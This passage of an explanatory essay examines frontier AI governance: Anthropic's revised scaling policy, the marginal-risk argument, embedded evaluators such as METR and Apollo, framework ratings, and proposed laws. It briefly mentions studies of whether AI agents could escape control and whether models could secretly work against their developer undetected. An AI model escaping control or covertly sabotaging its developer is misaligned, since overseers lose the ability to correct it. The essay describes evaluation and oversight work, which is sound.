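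The compulsory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and both promises to delay depend on that determination. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold, its finding triggered neither the review nor the promises. Mowshowitz has a related complaint about the August Risk Report. He thinks Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections there and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

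In Anthropic's defense, it has done more than its own rules require. It kept the weapons safeguards, added new ones for Fable 5, and let METR review its August report. A promise that a company can't keep alone is also of limited use, because the company will probably weaken it. But Anthropic can end a voluntary precaution without breaking any promise, and the public would have less warning than under the old policy. The critics are right that the rewrite gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, even if the company has not made full use of it.

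### Marginal risk

A developer can also concede that AI poses a serious risk but argue that its own model adds little to it. This argument from marginal risk is sometimes sound, because restricting a model protects few people if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

The argument that a model adds little risk beyond existing models understates the total risk when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers have equally capable models. The first release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and each later one adds 0.05 points, for a total of 1.2 points. Each developer can truthfully say that, given the other four models, its model adds only 0.05 points. Together, the five claims account for 0.25 points, and nobody takes responsibility for the other 0.95. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors could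 lower their standards together.

Anthropic's policy puts some limits on the argument. If the company judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how much that comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can't approve the Risk Report on their own. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors, must also approve it.

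This is a real check, but Anthropic decides when it applies, because the extra approval is needed only if the company rates the risk as high. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", and according to ai.rud.is neither of the two ratings that rose went above "low".

### Who makes the decision?

In ordinary cases, Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it.

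OpenAI's leaders make the decision with advice from its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required an internal governance body to judge the safety case adequate before the general release of a model with a critical capability. In all three companies, insiders decide whether the company has met its own burden of proof.

Anthropic has added some protections against a bad decision. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it doesn't judge the substance, so a wrong verdict could still pass. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.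 Mowshowitz points out that it did not do so for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto their findings. The company can, however, require redactions.

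METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving showed how far these rights go. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had removed evidence, and say whether its findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had persuaded METR, so readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

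Redaction had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of whether AI agents could escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted. The two studies covered different subjects, but evidence about how a company speeds up its research is especially useful to competitors, so outsiders may see the smallest share of the evidence on the threshold that is hardest to judge.

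A company can keep evidence from its competitors without keeping it from everyone. Byrne (2026), the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company declined, saying the redacted material could help other developers. On December 4 Byrne asked again, this time for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic's reason is a good one for not publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one for refusing to show it to legislators in confidence.

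OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

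Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but says the agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee. The first assessments also focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They could improve a control or alignment argument, but they would not settle whether a model can help a novice make a weapon.

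Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rules for formal outside reviews do exclude reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, dating or living with anyone who works there.

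The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning once and questioned its verdict once. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. If METR tells the public that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, it still can't make Anthropic act as if it had.

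### How raters score the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared twelve companies' frameworks with good practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with known methods.

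The low scores on two subjects matter most for borderline cases. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can say exactly what a developer has to prove. Companies also often left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

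These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and a score of 34% doesn't show how safe a company is compared with an airline. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

### Laws and shared limits

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risk acceptable after applying a safety margin. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, although the developer also makes the first judgment.

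California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. In borderline cases, the law may reward vague promises. A court can check whether a company kept a promise to strengthen safeguards at an uplift of 2.8, but a company that promises to act when it "determines" that a model is dangerous can avoid a violation by not making the determination.

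Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, none of which had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before companies release advanced models, so unresolved doubt could keep a model off the market. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harm their models cause, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

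Some limits would avoid the burden of proof. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Altman responded favorably. Their companies have also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower overall pace.

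The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait would apply to every new frontier model, so nobody would first have to show that a particular model had crossed a threshold. It would also give evaluators time to study the model, though METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not 14.

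Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of a company that is winning. That objection is stronger against the 14-day wait Anthropic chose for itself than against a longer one that legislators would set and a regulator could enforce.
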